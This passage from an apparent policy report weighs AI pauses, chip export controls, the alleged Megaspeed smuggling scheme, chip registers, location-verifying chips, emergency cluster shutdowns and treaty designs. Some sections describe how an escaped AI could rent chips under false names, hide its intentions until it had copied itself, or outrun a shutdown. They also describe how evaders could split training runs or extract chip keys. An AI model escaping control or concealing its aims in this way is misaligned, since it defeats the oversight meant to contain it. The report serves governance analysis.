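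Amodei estimates that American models are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If the lead is nine months and Chinese companies keep their speed, it would last nine months if American companies paused completely and 18 months if they went at half speed.

But Chinese developers might slow down too. They learn partly from American companies, by training their own models on American models' answers or by stealing methods. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that a US slowdown would leave them less to copy or steal. If American companies progressed at half their former speed and Chinese companies at three quarters of theirs, a nine-month American lead would last three years. Nobody has measured how much a US slowdown would slow Chinese companies, and the effect would shrink as they made more discoveries of their own.

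According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei thinks that the United States has other ways to hold China back, such as limits on chip exports, and that its lead leaves room for reasonable precautions. He rejects a pause partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Lifland would pause at once, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China was determined to race anyway, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing the lead. They disagree mainly about how much time safety work needs. The American lead might cover most of a year or two of work, but only an agreement between states could provide many years. Any such agreement, like a domestic ban, would need some way to detect secret training.

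### Chips and ideas that pile up during a pause

AI capabilities might jump suddenly after a pause, because companies could keep buying chips and researchers could keep improving algorithms while training was stopped. Ho and colleagues estimated a sixfold yearly gain in efficiency. At that rate, six months of research would let a developer get about 2.4 times as much out of the same chips (√6 ≈ 2.4). If its stock of chips also grew by half, the first training run after the pause would be about 3.7 times as powerful as the one it replaced. Regulators and safety researchers would then face a larger step than if training had continued.

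This is a serious problem for a pause like the one the 2023 letter proposed, which restricted only training. It is less serious for a cap on research computing power, because fewer experiments should produce fewer new ideas. A government could also end a pause gradually, for example by allowing each new model only a limited increase in computing power over the last. But companies would still have the chips and would press for permission to use them. Muehlhauser's preference for saving a slowdown for the most dangerous period also makes sense here, because a short pause helps most when a few extra months of safety work would matter more than the jump that follows.

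### Lives lost to delay

One of Amodei's reasons for rejecting a pause is that it would delay AI's benefits. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would eventually reduce that number by 10%, postponing it by a year would lead to about six million more deaths.

The delay could still prevent more deaths than it caused. If progress is rapid, the 2026 expert panel gave a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2050. That amounts to at least 40 million expected deaths (5% × 10% × 8 billion). A year's delay that caused six million deaths would therefore have to remove about 15% of the danger to be worthwhile. Under the panel's slow-progress forecast, the expected deaths fall to eight million, and the delay would have to remove 75%. The delay would save nobody if companies wasted it, which is a further reason to care about what they do with the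 time.

The number of deaths caused by delaying medical advances depends on which work stops. Hospitals and drug companies could keep using existing models during a pause on training new ones, and under SB 27's waiting period they could buy the new ones too. A ban limited to superintelligence would cause fewer deaths than a general pause if weaker systems can deliver most of the medical benefits. The ban's death toll would be much higher if only superintelligence could cure the main diseases of old age.

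### Public opinion

Americans consistently favour caution in polls about AI. Torres's *AI Safety Briefing* lists a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, in which 80% of respondents supported safety rules even if they slowed AI development. In an October 2025 poll by the Future of Life Institute, 64% said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe. Hashim and colleagues report that voters in a December 2026 poll for their publication, *Transformer*, wanted the next president to back a slowdown.

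These answers are weaker support for any particular bill. People who accept slower progress in exchange for safety may not want it for its own sake, and few would reject "proven safe" as a standard in a survey. The Future of Life Institute also campaigns for a prohibition. The questions that Torres lists do not mention that cures might be delayed or that China might take the lead, which opponents would raise in a campaign. AI researchers were much more evenly divided about the speed of progress when Grace and colleagues surveyed them in 2023. But if the 64% figure is roughly right, the second condition of the Superintelligence Statement, strong public support for going ahead, is far from being met.

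## Controls on AI chips and data centres

Officials can't enforce a cap on research computing or a ban on certain training runs unless they know who has the computers. Hardware is the easiest part of AI to find. An engineer can copy a trained model in minutes, or remember a new algorithm and take it to a competitor, but a large training run needs tens of thousands of advanced chips working together for weeks. A server with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips weighs about 130 kilograms and draws up to 10 kilowatts. The servers in a cluster of 100,000 H100s therefore weigh about 1,600 tonnes and draw up to 125 megawatts before cooling, roughly what 100,000 American homes use. At 40% of its top speed, the cluster would take about a month to do 10²⁶ operations.

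Very few companies can make such chips:

| Stage | Main companies | What governments can control |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon | ASML in the Netherlands, the only seller of the most advanced kind | Sales, spare parts and repairs |
| Chip production | TSMC in Taiwan | Which customers and designs the factory may accept |
| High-speed memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Exports |
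| Chip design | Nvidia, followed by Google, AMD and others | Exports and security features |
| Servers | Super Micro, Dell and several Taiwanese firms | Records of buyers |
| Data centres | Cloud companies and AI developers | Registration, customer checks and shutdown |

Controls on the early stages of the supply chain involve the fewest companies but take effect slowly, because factories keep the machines they already own. Controls on finished chips take effect sooner, but officials have to track millions of chips through distributors and resellers. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates chip sales from 2022 to 2025 at about 20 million H100-equivalents, a unit that counts a newer, faster chip as more than one H100.

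### Export controls

Since October 2022, American companies have needed a licence from the Commerce Department to sell the most advanced AI chips to China. The controls reduce the risk of mass death only indirectly. With fewer chips, Chinese developers take longer to catch up, so American companies can slow down more for safety without losing their lead. The Chinese armed forces may also get less computing power for weapons. But the controls don't stop an American company from training a dangerous model in the United States, and they give China a strong reason to build its own chip industry.

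Smugglers have weakened the controls considerably. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that they moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of China's AI computing power and 3% of the world's.

Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated the total smuggling of AI chips into China in two ways. It first added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists had described as diverted or missing, almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted the sum for false allegations and undetected smuggling, guessing that between 10% and 80% of smuggling is discovered. It also multiplied the number of dealers in banned chips inside China by the amount each might sell. The first method gave about 530,000 H100-equivalents and the second about 700,000. Their rough agreement is some reassurance, but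 both rest on guesses about a hidden trade. Customs records also point to large-scale smuggling. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports.

The controls have probably still had an effect. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had only about a tenth of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and dealers have sold some smuggled chips for twice what the manufacturer charges. The size of the effect is unclear because nobody knows how many chips China would have bought in an open market.

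Washington has also loosened the controls. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began considering licences to export Nvidia's H200 to China. The chip is about as fast as the H100 but has more memory. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), by the American think tank IFP, estimated that the new rule could permit exports of up to a million chips. If the department approved them all, China would legally receive about one and a half times the computing power that Epoch AI thinks it got from smugglers through 2025.

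### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025, according to Bloomberg reporting quoted by Epoch AI. When Nvidia inspected its data centres, it found servers containing only about 86,000 of them. The other 50,000 chips may not all have gone to China, and Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing.

On 8 December 2026, American prosecutors charged three men, including a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, with diverting Nvidia servers to China. The men allegedly acted for Megaspeed and its customers, some of whom reportedly had ties to the Chinese military (Oreskovic, 2026, *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed*). They allegedly hid the real buyers behind front companies and used replica servers to pass American inspections after the real ones were gone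 (The Korea Times, 2026, *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China*). Prosecutors have not accused Nvidia or its chief executive, Jensen Huang, of taking part.

Huang had testified to both houses of Congress the week before. Much of the questioning concerned his relationship with a former Megaspeed executive whom American officials suspect of spying for China. He began an 11-hour interview with two House committees by stating that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had diverted no chips to China. By the end he agreed that some Nvidia chips had been diverted there, according to Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee (quoted in Gioino, 2026, *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*). Hashim and colleagues reported that at the Senate hearing Elizabeth Warren challenged Huang's earlier claim that Nvidia had "counted every one" of the chips it shipped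 to Megaspeed.

In May 2025, Commerce Department investigators asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed. Nvidia says that it voluntarily stopped selling to the company in June, and that the department had neither blacklisted Megaspeed nor sent the formal letter that would have required Nvidia to apply for a licence. Members of both parties now want to know why the department took neither step. If Nvidia's account is right, officials failed to use a power they already had, and no new technology would have made up for that.

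The scandal helped supporters of stricter controls. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported on 9 December that the House had included three chip bills in its final version of the annual defence bill, which Congress was on track to pass within days. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell generation to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. The Match Act concerns chipmaking equipment, and the Chip Security Act would require checks on the location of exported chips. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, had persuaded Congress to drop a similar measure from the defence bill. Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) noted that Blackwell is one generation ahead of the H200, which Washington still allows into China case by case.

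### Registers of large chip holdings

Under a register, sellers would report the serial number and buyer of each advanced chip, and owners would report when they moved, sold or scrapped one. Officials would then know who could train a frontier model, and a secret training project would be harder to equip, though the register would not prevent a disaster by itself.

Inspectors could detect large losses by checking a small random sample of chips. If the reported figures for Megaspeed are right, 37% of its chips were missing. An inspector who asked to see ten chips, chosen at random by serial number, would have had about a 99% chance of finding at least one missing (1 − 0.63¹⁰). If only 1% were missing, the inspector would need to check about 300 chips for a 95% chance of finding at least one missing.

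An owner could evade a register by dividing chips among shell companies that each stay below the reporting limit, or by using chips bought before the register began. The register would also miss chips that China makes for itself.

The United States briefly had a register of this kind under Executive Order 14110, which required owners to report any cluster that could perform more than 10²⁰ operations per second, about the capacity of 100,000 H100s. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), a version of the Chip Security Act that the Michigan Republican offered in June, would let the Commerce Department keep a record of the location and current user of every covered chip abroad. It would not apply to chips inside the United States, where American companies could train a dangerous model. A domestic register would need another law, but it could probably be working within a year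 of passage, since manufacturers and large buyers already keep most of the records it would need.

### Customer checks by cloud providers

Developers can train AI models on rented chips. About 9 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold through 2025 are available to rent, according to *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*. That is nearly 14 times Epoch AI's middle estimate of the number smuggled into China. Chinese companies can generally rent chips in other countries legally, unless they are on a sanctions list or use the chips for a forbidden purpose.

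Customer checks would work much like those at banks. Before renting out a large number of chips, a cloud company would find out who the customer is, who owns it and who is paying. Without reading the customer's files, the company could then watch for signs of a big training run, such as thousands of chips exchanging data constantly for weeks. The checks would help against terrorists and hostile governments. They might also help with loss of control, because an AI system that had copied itself out of a laboratory would need chips to run on, and renting them under a false name would be one of its easier options.

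The usual ways to evade the rule are to use false identities, front companies or providers in countries with no such rule. A customer could also split the work among several providers. Ten thousand H100s running at 40% of top speed need almost ten months to do 10²⁶ operations, but if a developer rented 1,000 from each of ten companies, no company would see the whole run. Training across distant sites is slower and more awkward, but researchers are getting better at it. Catching a divided run would require providers to report large rentals to an agency that could add them up.

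ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the United States needs customer checks or something similar even to enforce its existing policies. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made American cloud companies verify foreign customers and report large training runs, but the Biden administration left office without completing it. The department could revive the proposal and have it working within two years. Foreign cloud providers would be harder to regulate, but Washington could require them to check their customers as a condition of buying American chips.

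### Chips that report their location

A location check relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends back the result, and the server measures how long the exchange took. A signal covers about 200 km of optical fibre per millisecond and has to travel both ways, so

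greatest possible distance = 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

If a chip's reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the server contacts it, the chip is within about 1,000 km of the server. It is probably much closer, since cables rarely run straight and every router on the way adds a delay. An owner can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its reply, but cannot make it seem closer than it is.

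If a chip that is supposed to be in a data centre in Johor, the part of Malaysia next to Singapore, answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it cannot be in mainland China or on the Chinese island of Hainan, which is nearly 2,000 km away. Even if a smuggler built a radio link, whose signals travel at about 300 km per millisecond, a 10-millisecond round trip would limit the distance to 1,500 km. The method works less well near the border. Hanoi is about 150 km from China, so a chip there would have to answer a local server within 1.5 milliseconds to show that it was not in China, and ordinary network delays could use up much of that time. Officials would therefore need a landmark server in or beside the data centre.

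A smuggler could not fool the check by having a machine near the landmark server forward the request to a chip in China, because the reply would arrive too late. A smuggler who extracted the chip's secret key could get around this, because a machine near the server could then sign the reply itself. The simplest evasion is to disconnect the chip, so officials would have to treat a missing reply as a warning. Even so, location checks would have made the alleged Megaspeed scheme much harder to hide. A replica server could not have signed a reply, and 50,000 unresponsive chips would have attracted attention without anyone visiting a warehouse.

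Huizenga's version would require a security mechanism on exported AI chips within one year of becoming law. If the final law keeps that timetable, the rule could apply by the end of 2027, well within the two years. Besides a signal, the amendment would accept regular site audits, which the replica servers allegedly defeated, or statements from trusted American companies that all their chips are accounted for. It does not direct the Commerce Department to require a kill switch, so a chip that failed the check would keep working, and officials could only investigate and stop the next shipment.

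The chip industry has given conflicting accounts of whether tracking chips is practical. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). Nvidia's later conduct supports Foster's account. Prokerala's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reported that, days before Huang testified, the company announced that smaller cloud providers outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which verifies chips' identity and location for government audits.

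The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law objects that a tracking mechanism could give hackers a new way in. It compares the proposal to the Clipper chip, an encryption device with a built-in government backdoor that the Clinton administration promoted in the 1990s. A researcher at AT&T found a major flaw in it in 1994, and only one commercial phone used it. The comparison is fair for a chip that officials could disable remotely, but weaker for one that only signs a random number, because the reply reveals nothing about the customer's data. Badly written software on such a chip could still create a security hole.

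### Emergency shutdown of large clusters

A shutdown power is mainly a defence against loss of control. If a model in training began attacking outside systems, officials could order the data centre to stop, either under an emergency clause like the one in the SAFE AI Act draft or under the bill that Representatives Lieu and Moran introduced in July. The order would be useful only if staff could carry it out quickly.

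In an emergency shutdown, data centre staff should first cut the network connections so that the model cannot be copied out, then stop the chips, and then switch off both grid and backup power. Cutting the grid supply alone would not be enough, because data centres have batteries and diesel generators that take over when the grid fails. A one-terabyte model could be copied out over a connection of 100 gigabits per second in 80 seconds, so the network cut-off would have to be automatic or controlled by someone on duty.

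Shutting down the original cluster achieves much less once a copy of the model has escaped. The copy could be in another country, and running a model takes far fewer chips than training it, perhaps only a few servers' worth. A capable system might also hide its intentions until it had made copies. A company could evade a rule requiring shutdown switches more simply, by moving work to sites too small to need one.

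False alarms at a cluster used only for training would be fairly cheap. At a rental price of about $2 per chip per hour, stopping 100,000 chips for a day would cost roughly $5 million. Shutting down a cloud data centre that also serves hospitals or banks could hurt people, and a hacker who gained control of the switch could cause that harm deliberately. Operators would need to keep essential services on separate machines and practise the shutdown procedure regularly. Large American sites could install the switches and hold drills within two years, but this would not cover clusters abroad.

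### How falling costs weaken hardware controls

Every measure based on counting chips becomes weaker as developers learn to do more with fewer of them. At the sixfold yearly gain in efficiency that Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated, the number of H100s needed to reach one fixed level of ability in a month would fall quickly:

| Time since the first model reached that level | H100s needed |
|---|---|
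| At the start | 100,000 |
| One year | about 17,000 |
| Two years | about 2,800 |
| Three years | about 460 |

A registration or shutdown rule for clusters of more than 10,000 H100s would cover the first developer to reach a dangerous ability, but others could reach it about 15 months later using clusters too small for the rule to cover. Lowering the threshold to 1,000 chips would extend that period to about two and a half years. These are rough estimates, and newer chips would shorten both periods if the law counts chips instead of computing power.

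Legislators could keep lowering the limit, but the number of sites to watch would rise quickly. Epoch AI found that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the world's total stock of computing power grows at that rate while the amount needed to reach a given level of AI ability falls sixfold a year, the number of clusters that could reach that level may rise as much as 15-fold a year. Ten such sites could become 150 in one year and more than 2,000 in two, and by then the rule would cover many universities and ordinary businesses.

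Hardware controls are less effective against misuse than against loss of control. A new and poorly understood system will probably appear first at one of the largest sites, where officials could find it and stop it. A terrorist can wait until a model able to design a pathogen can be trained on a few hundred chips, or download a model that someone else has trained. Hardware controls can delay such an attacker by only a year or two.

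## Agreements between states

A national law can restrain developers in one country, but an engineered virus or an escaped AI system could kill people in every country. Each government also fears that if it restricts its own companies, a rival will build the most powerful systems first. An agreement would let several governments accept the same limits at the same time, so that none falls behind the others by restricting its companies.

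### Why countries race

Suppose that countries A and B must each decide whether to race or hold back. The invented numbers below show how good each outcome looks to each country's leaders, assuming for now that they ignore the chance that AI kills everyone.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A 80, B 80 | A 40, B 90 |
| **A races** | A 90, B 40 | A 50, B 50 |

If B holds back, A gets 90 by racing and 80 by holding back. If B races, A gets 50 by racing and 40 by holding back. A therefore races whatever B does, and B reasons the same way. Both race and get 50, though each would have got 80 if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to hold back doesn't solve it, because each country would still gain by breaking its word.

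Reliable checking can solve this problem. Suppose B starts racing as soon as it catches A cheating, so that A ends up with 50. If the chance of catching A in time is d, cheating is worth 90 − 40d on average, which is less than 80 when d is above 25%. Inspectors can therefore miss many violations and still deter cheating. But the chance of detection must be higher when A has more to gain. If A's leaders thought that reaching superintelligence first would bring lasting military dominance, worth 200, they would cheat unless the chance of getting caught in time was above 80% (200 − 150d < 80).

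Fear of the technology itself also changes the choice. Suppose both governments come to believe that everyone will die with a probability of 20% if one country races and 30% if both do. Counting that outcome as zero, the table becomes:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A 80, B 80 | A 32, B 72 |
| **A races** | A 72, B 32 | A 35, B 35 |

Neither country now wants to cheat on a partner that keeps its word, because cheating would yield 72, less than the 80 from keeping the agreement. But if B races, A still does slightly better by racing too. A should hold back if it thinks B is more than about 27% likely to do the same, so the main purpose of inspections is now to reassure each country that the other is holding back. If leaders were certain that any race would kill everyone, they would have no reason to race.

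For an agreement to work, both governments have to believe in the danger. If only one does, the other will still race, and the first will then race as well. Smith (2026), in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*, therefore wants campaigners to make China "properly scared", along with sceptics in the West.

Countries other than the United States and China also matter in practice. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that an American pause alone would last around six months before a Chinese company caught up. A pause by only the United States and China might last a couple of years.

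### Three designs for a treaty

Andrea Miotti of ControlAI wrote the earliest of the three designs, for Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. *Taking control* (Miotti, 2025) would move the most advanced research into a single laboratory run by many governments, the Multinational AGI Consortium. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews the treaty proposals published since 2023 and proposes a conditional treaty, under which companies could keep developing large models unless tests found an unacceptable danger. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence, want to halt progress towards it, possibly for decades.

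| | Miotti | Scholefield and colleagues | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is limited | Training above 10²⁴ operations, except in the joint laboratory; somewhat smaller runs need proof of safety | Training above a threshold set by national AI safety institutes | Training above 10²⁴ operations; research that leads towards superintelligence |
| How officials check | Monitoring of data centres, a register of large training runs, audits | Repeated tests during training, audits of developers, records of chip sales, inspections | Inspectors with access to the chips, interviews with researchers, whistleblowers, intelligence agencies |
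| What happens on a breach | Regulators stop the training run or withdraw the model; states that stay out face sanctions and chip export controls | The developer's own government must pause the model | Sanctions and visa bans, then action to disrupt the project |

Under Miotti's plan, a company would have to prove that the risk of extinction was acceptably low before training a fairly large model. It might have to show, for example, that the system could not deceive people unless instructed to. Miotti admits that AI experts do not know how to prove this, so the rule would in effect ban such training until they learned how. The joint laboratory would end the race between companies, but its member states would have to trust one another with the most powerful AI systems in the world. Scholefield and colleagues do not exempt such a laboratory.

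Scholefield and colleagues' own proposed treaty would require much less of governments and would ideally cover military systems too. It relies heavily on tests, which cannot show that a model is safe, and on each government to police its own companies. It lists no penalty for a government that refuses. When they wrote, China had no official AI safety institute, although five Chinese organisations together did similar work. To attract members, they favour offering trade benefits and a share in the technology. They cite research finding that treaties have worked better when they concern trade or finance and include means of enforcement.

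The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft is the only one of the three that restricts research directly. It does so because better algorithms let developers train more capable models under any fixed cap on training. At the sixfold yearly gain in efficiency that Ho and colleagues estimated, a training run of 10²⁴ operations at the end of 2026 could match one of about 2 × 10²⁶ operations three years earlier, which is ten times the estimate for GPT-4. Scher and colleagues use an older estimate of a threefold yearly gain, at which a run at the cap would still match one slightly larger than GPT-4's.

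They think officials could monitor the research because only thousands or tens of thousands of people can do it. Training runs using between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval, and inspectors would check that developers used only known methods. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. Companies could keep running existing models. The limits would end only after researchers had been solving alignment problems for years and had agreed on methods for superintelligence.

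Scher and colleagues accept that the United States would give up its lead, that inspections could leak secrets and that governments could abuse the power to track researchers. They argue that a single company or government in control of superintelligence would threaten freedom more. The draft's last resort is to disrupt a project, which presumably includes sabotage and perhaps force. An attack on a data centre in a nuclear-armed country could start the kind of war that the agreement is supposed to prevent.

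None of these treaties is a near-term option, but Scher and colleagues propose building up to theirs in stages, starting with measures that help governments trust each other.

### Steps that could happen sooner

Trump and President Xi Jinping of China agreed in September 2026 to create an AI safety channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. If an American company's agents escaped and broke into Chinese power stations, Chinese officials might think the US government had ordered an attack. A quick call could prevent retaliation and help Chinese engineers stop the agents. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963 for similar reasons. But a government can only warn others about an escape it knows about, and California's reporting law did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack.

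**Shared red lines.** Governments could agree that nobody may use AI in certain ways, such as to make biological weapons. The day after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Biden and Xi had made a narrower statement in 2024 about the decision to use nuclear weapons. Such promises are easy to make, but outsiders can't easily check them, and an officer who takes only seconds to approve every target a computer suggests is still technically involved.

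**Joint testing.** The American and British AI safety institutes jointly tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in 2024. Chinese and American officials are unlikely to give each other full access to their best models, because a test of hacking ability could reveal how to attack the other side. They could still agree on a method, each test their own country's models, and compare the results.

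**The Manchester Compact.** Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of major economies that includes the United States and China, in 2027. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants the group to agree on four "guardrails", set out in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026):

- People can tell when an AI system is going wrong and can step in.
- Developers tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly.
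- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- AI serves science and medicine and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

The AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami, and Burnham has offered the institute's expertise to other countries. The guardrails do not limit training or research. Burnham has named no penalty for ignoring them, and G20 statements are not legally binding. Agreement could still help parliaments pass similar laws and help companies satisfy several regulators with one set of tests.

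Britain plans to seek this agreement before it introduces its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). That order is risky because the G20 works by consensus, so a single government could delay rules that Britain could pass on its own. *How the UK should push for safer AI* (Krasodomski, 2026) stresses that Britain needs both the United States and China on board.

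### The United Nations

On 23 September 2026, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman asked the UN Security Council to set safeguards for the technology their companies were building. Altman warned that people could "lose control of the future to AI". Amodei wanted governments to agree not to let AI build biological weapons, to work out how to verify what models can do, and to adopt common standards for testing and for preventing misuse and loss of control. Both also said no single company or country should hold the power of AI, according to ABC News' *For the sake of humanity, please control the AI technology we created* (2026).

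Two days earlier, OpenAI had proposed a global coalition on AI safety led by the United States (Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI calls for global US-led coalition on AI safety*). A coalition of allies would be easier to form than a UN agreement, but one that left out China would not end the race with China.

The Council's members were divided. Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, said governments could not ignore the executives "because they are right". Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, replied that worries about control were no reason to pause AI or constrain it with a new global structure. Fu Cong, China's ambassador, said every country should be free to choose its own AI technology. He warned against rival technology blocs and called on countries to promote open-source models. Open-sourcing a dangerous model would make it much harder to recall.

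The UN has so far mainly organised studies and discussions. In 2024 its High-Level Advisory Body on AI decided not to recommend an international AI agency for the time being. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a yearly dialogue between governments. Both are limited to non-military AI, and neither can make rules. The panel could still be useful if Chinese and American officials both accepted its account of the risks, since the two sides are unlikely to both show restraint if only one sees a danger.

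### What Washington and Beijing say

President Trump rejects global AI rules but is willing to negotiate with Xi. In September he called AI oversight a "globalist scheme" (Roytburg, *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*, 2026). A few days later he agreed to the safety channel. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, he again opposed global regulation (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). The next day he said that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails".

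The official Chinese account is vaguer. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) quotes Xi as saying that the two countries should coordinate against AI's security risks and keep AI under human control. This is compatible with the American version, but it commits China to very little.

Chinese official language about extinction has changed faster. *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that in mid-September Beijing dismissed the latest American warnings as "fearmongering" and seemed more worried that people would use AI to divide society. Two months later *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theoretical journal, warned that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations during an "intelligence explosion" and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt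 Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

The essay did not call for a slowdown, and some readers may take it as the journal's opinion rather than a change of policy. Chinese companies are also interested in AI that improves itself, and the developer Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". The blogger jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies increasingly expect AI as capable as people, but do not yet take superintelligence seriously. If that is right, many of them still see their situation as something like the first table above, in which the worst outcome is to fall behind.

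### Lessons from nuclear and biological weapons

In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give up all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. They destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991 and let each other's inspectors watch. Each side also kept inspectors stationed full-time outside one of the other's missile factories. The inspections worked, but they ended in 2001, and the trust they had built faded while the ban was still in force. The United States accused Russia in 2014 of having tested a banned missile, and left the treaty in 2019.

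The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans an entire class of weapons but has no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped write it and then secretly expanded its own programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people, many of them in apparently civilian institutes. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed tainted meat, and Russia did not admit the leak until 1992.

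Other countries have a fair chance of noticing the site and equipment used to train a frontier model, as they do with missile production. But unlike missile inspectors, who only have to find the missiles, AI inspectors also have to know what the chips are doing, because the same data centre can run a medical chatbot one day and train a forbidden model the next. Inspectors face the same problem with vaccine plants that could also grow anthrax.

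AI research and the use of finished models are closer to biological programmes, because ideas and copied models are much harder to find than large data centres. The hardware covered by an AI treaty could also become very small. Scher and colleagues would allow 16 chips outside monitored sites, and two servers holding that many H100s weigh about 260 kg, while one Soviet SS-20 missile weighed 37 tonnes. As training gets cheaper, more of the dangerous work will become as easy to hide as a biological programme. Governments that want a verifiable agreement therefore have a reason to start early, while the largest training runs are still hard to conceal.

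Treaties can also give inspectors powers that nobody uses. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a surprise inspection of another, but no member did so in the convention's first 25 years. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap (2023)*, which Miotti drafted with Akash Wasil, uses principles from this convention and from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Routine inspections would probably be more reliable, because they could begin without one government having to accuse another.

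### Whether agreement is within reach

*Taking control* imagined most major AI powers signing a treaty within a year of the 2023 summit, but none has. The missile treaty took six years to negotiate, and the United States can ratify a treaty only with the support of two thirds of the Senate. Several researchers cited by Scholefield and colleagues think that rivalry and different approaches to regulation rule out a treaty in the near future, and would rely on voluntary standards and declarations instead.

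New American limits on AI chips are already straining the truce between the United States and China, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026). Chinese leaders may suspect that a cap on computing power is another way to keep them behind, and American leaders may see little reason to stop while their country is ahead. The invented tables give both countries the same payoffs, but a real agreement might have to compensate one of them.

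Supporters reply that the incidents of 2026 have changed what governments want. Agents that escape from an American laboratory can attack a hospital or ministry anywhere, so even a government that doubts AI could cause extinction has an interest in how foreign companies contain their models. Burnham announced his plan shortly after a cyberattack on Britain's welfare ministry, which he said AI tools had probably made possible. He also said that self-improving AI had "come a lot closer in recent months", according to CNA's *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Scher and colleagues saw no political will for their proposed agreement in November 2025. A year later, the leaders of both main powers were at least discussing human control of AI with each other.

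This is good evidence that governments are more willing to talk, but it gives little reason to expect them to accept limits, because neither Washington nor Beijing has offered to slow AI development. The safety channel, a few red lines and some version of the Manchester Compact look achievable by the end of 2028. A verified cap on training looks unachievable by then unless something frightens both governments much more than the events of 2026 did.

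Frightened governments have reached agreements quickly before. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war. The following July, after years of failed talks, they and Britain negotiated a ban on nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water in less than two weeks. They left out underground tests because they could not agree on inspections. Scientists from both sides had been studying how to detect explosions since 1958, so the negotiators knew which tests they could monitor from a distance. American and Chinese engineers could do similar work on AI now, for example by trying out inspection methods at one data centre in each country, without either government promising to slow AI development.

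## Defences against engineered pandemics, cyberattacks and automated weapons

A government can make its people harder to kill without a treaty or a view on how likely extinction is. A hospital with enough good masks is safer from a new virus whether a terrorist designed the virus with AI, a laboratory leaked it or it came from a bat. Researchers call a society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it "resilience". *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) gave an early account of the idea, covering ways to avoid, defend against and remedy harmful uses of AI.

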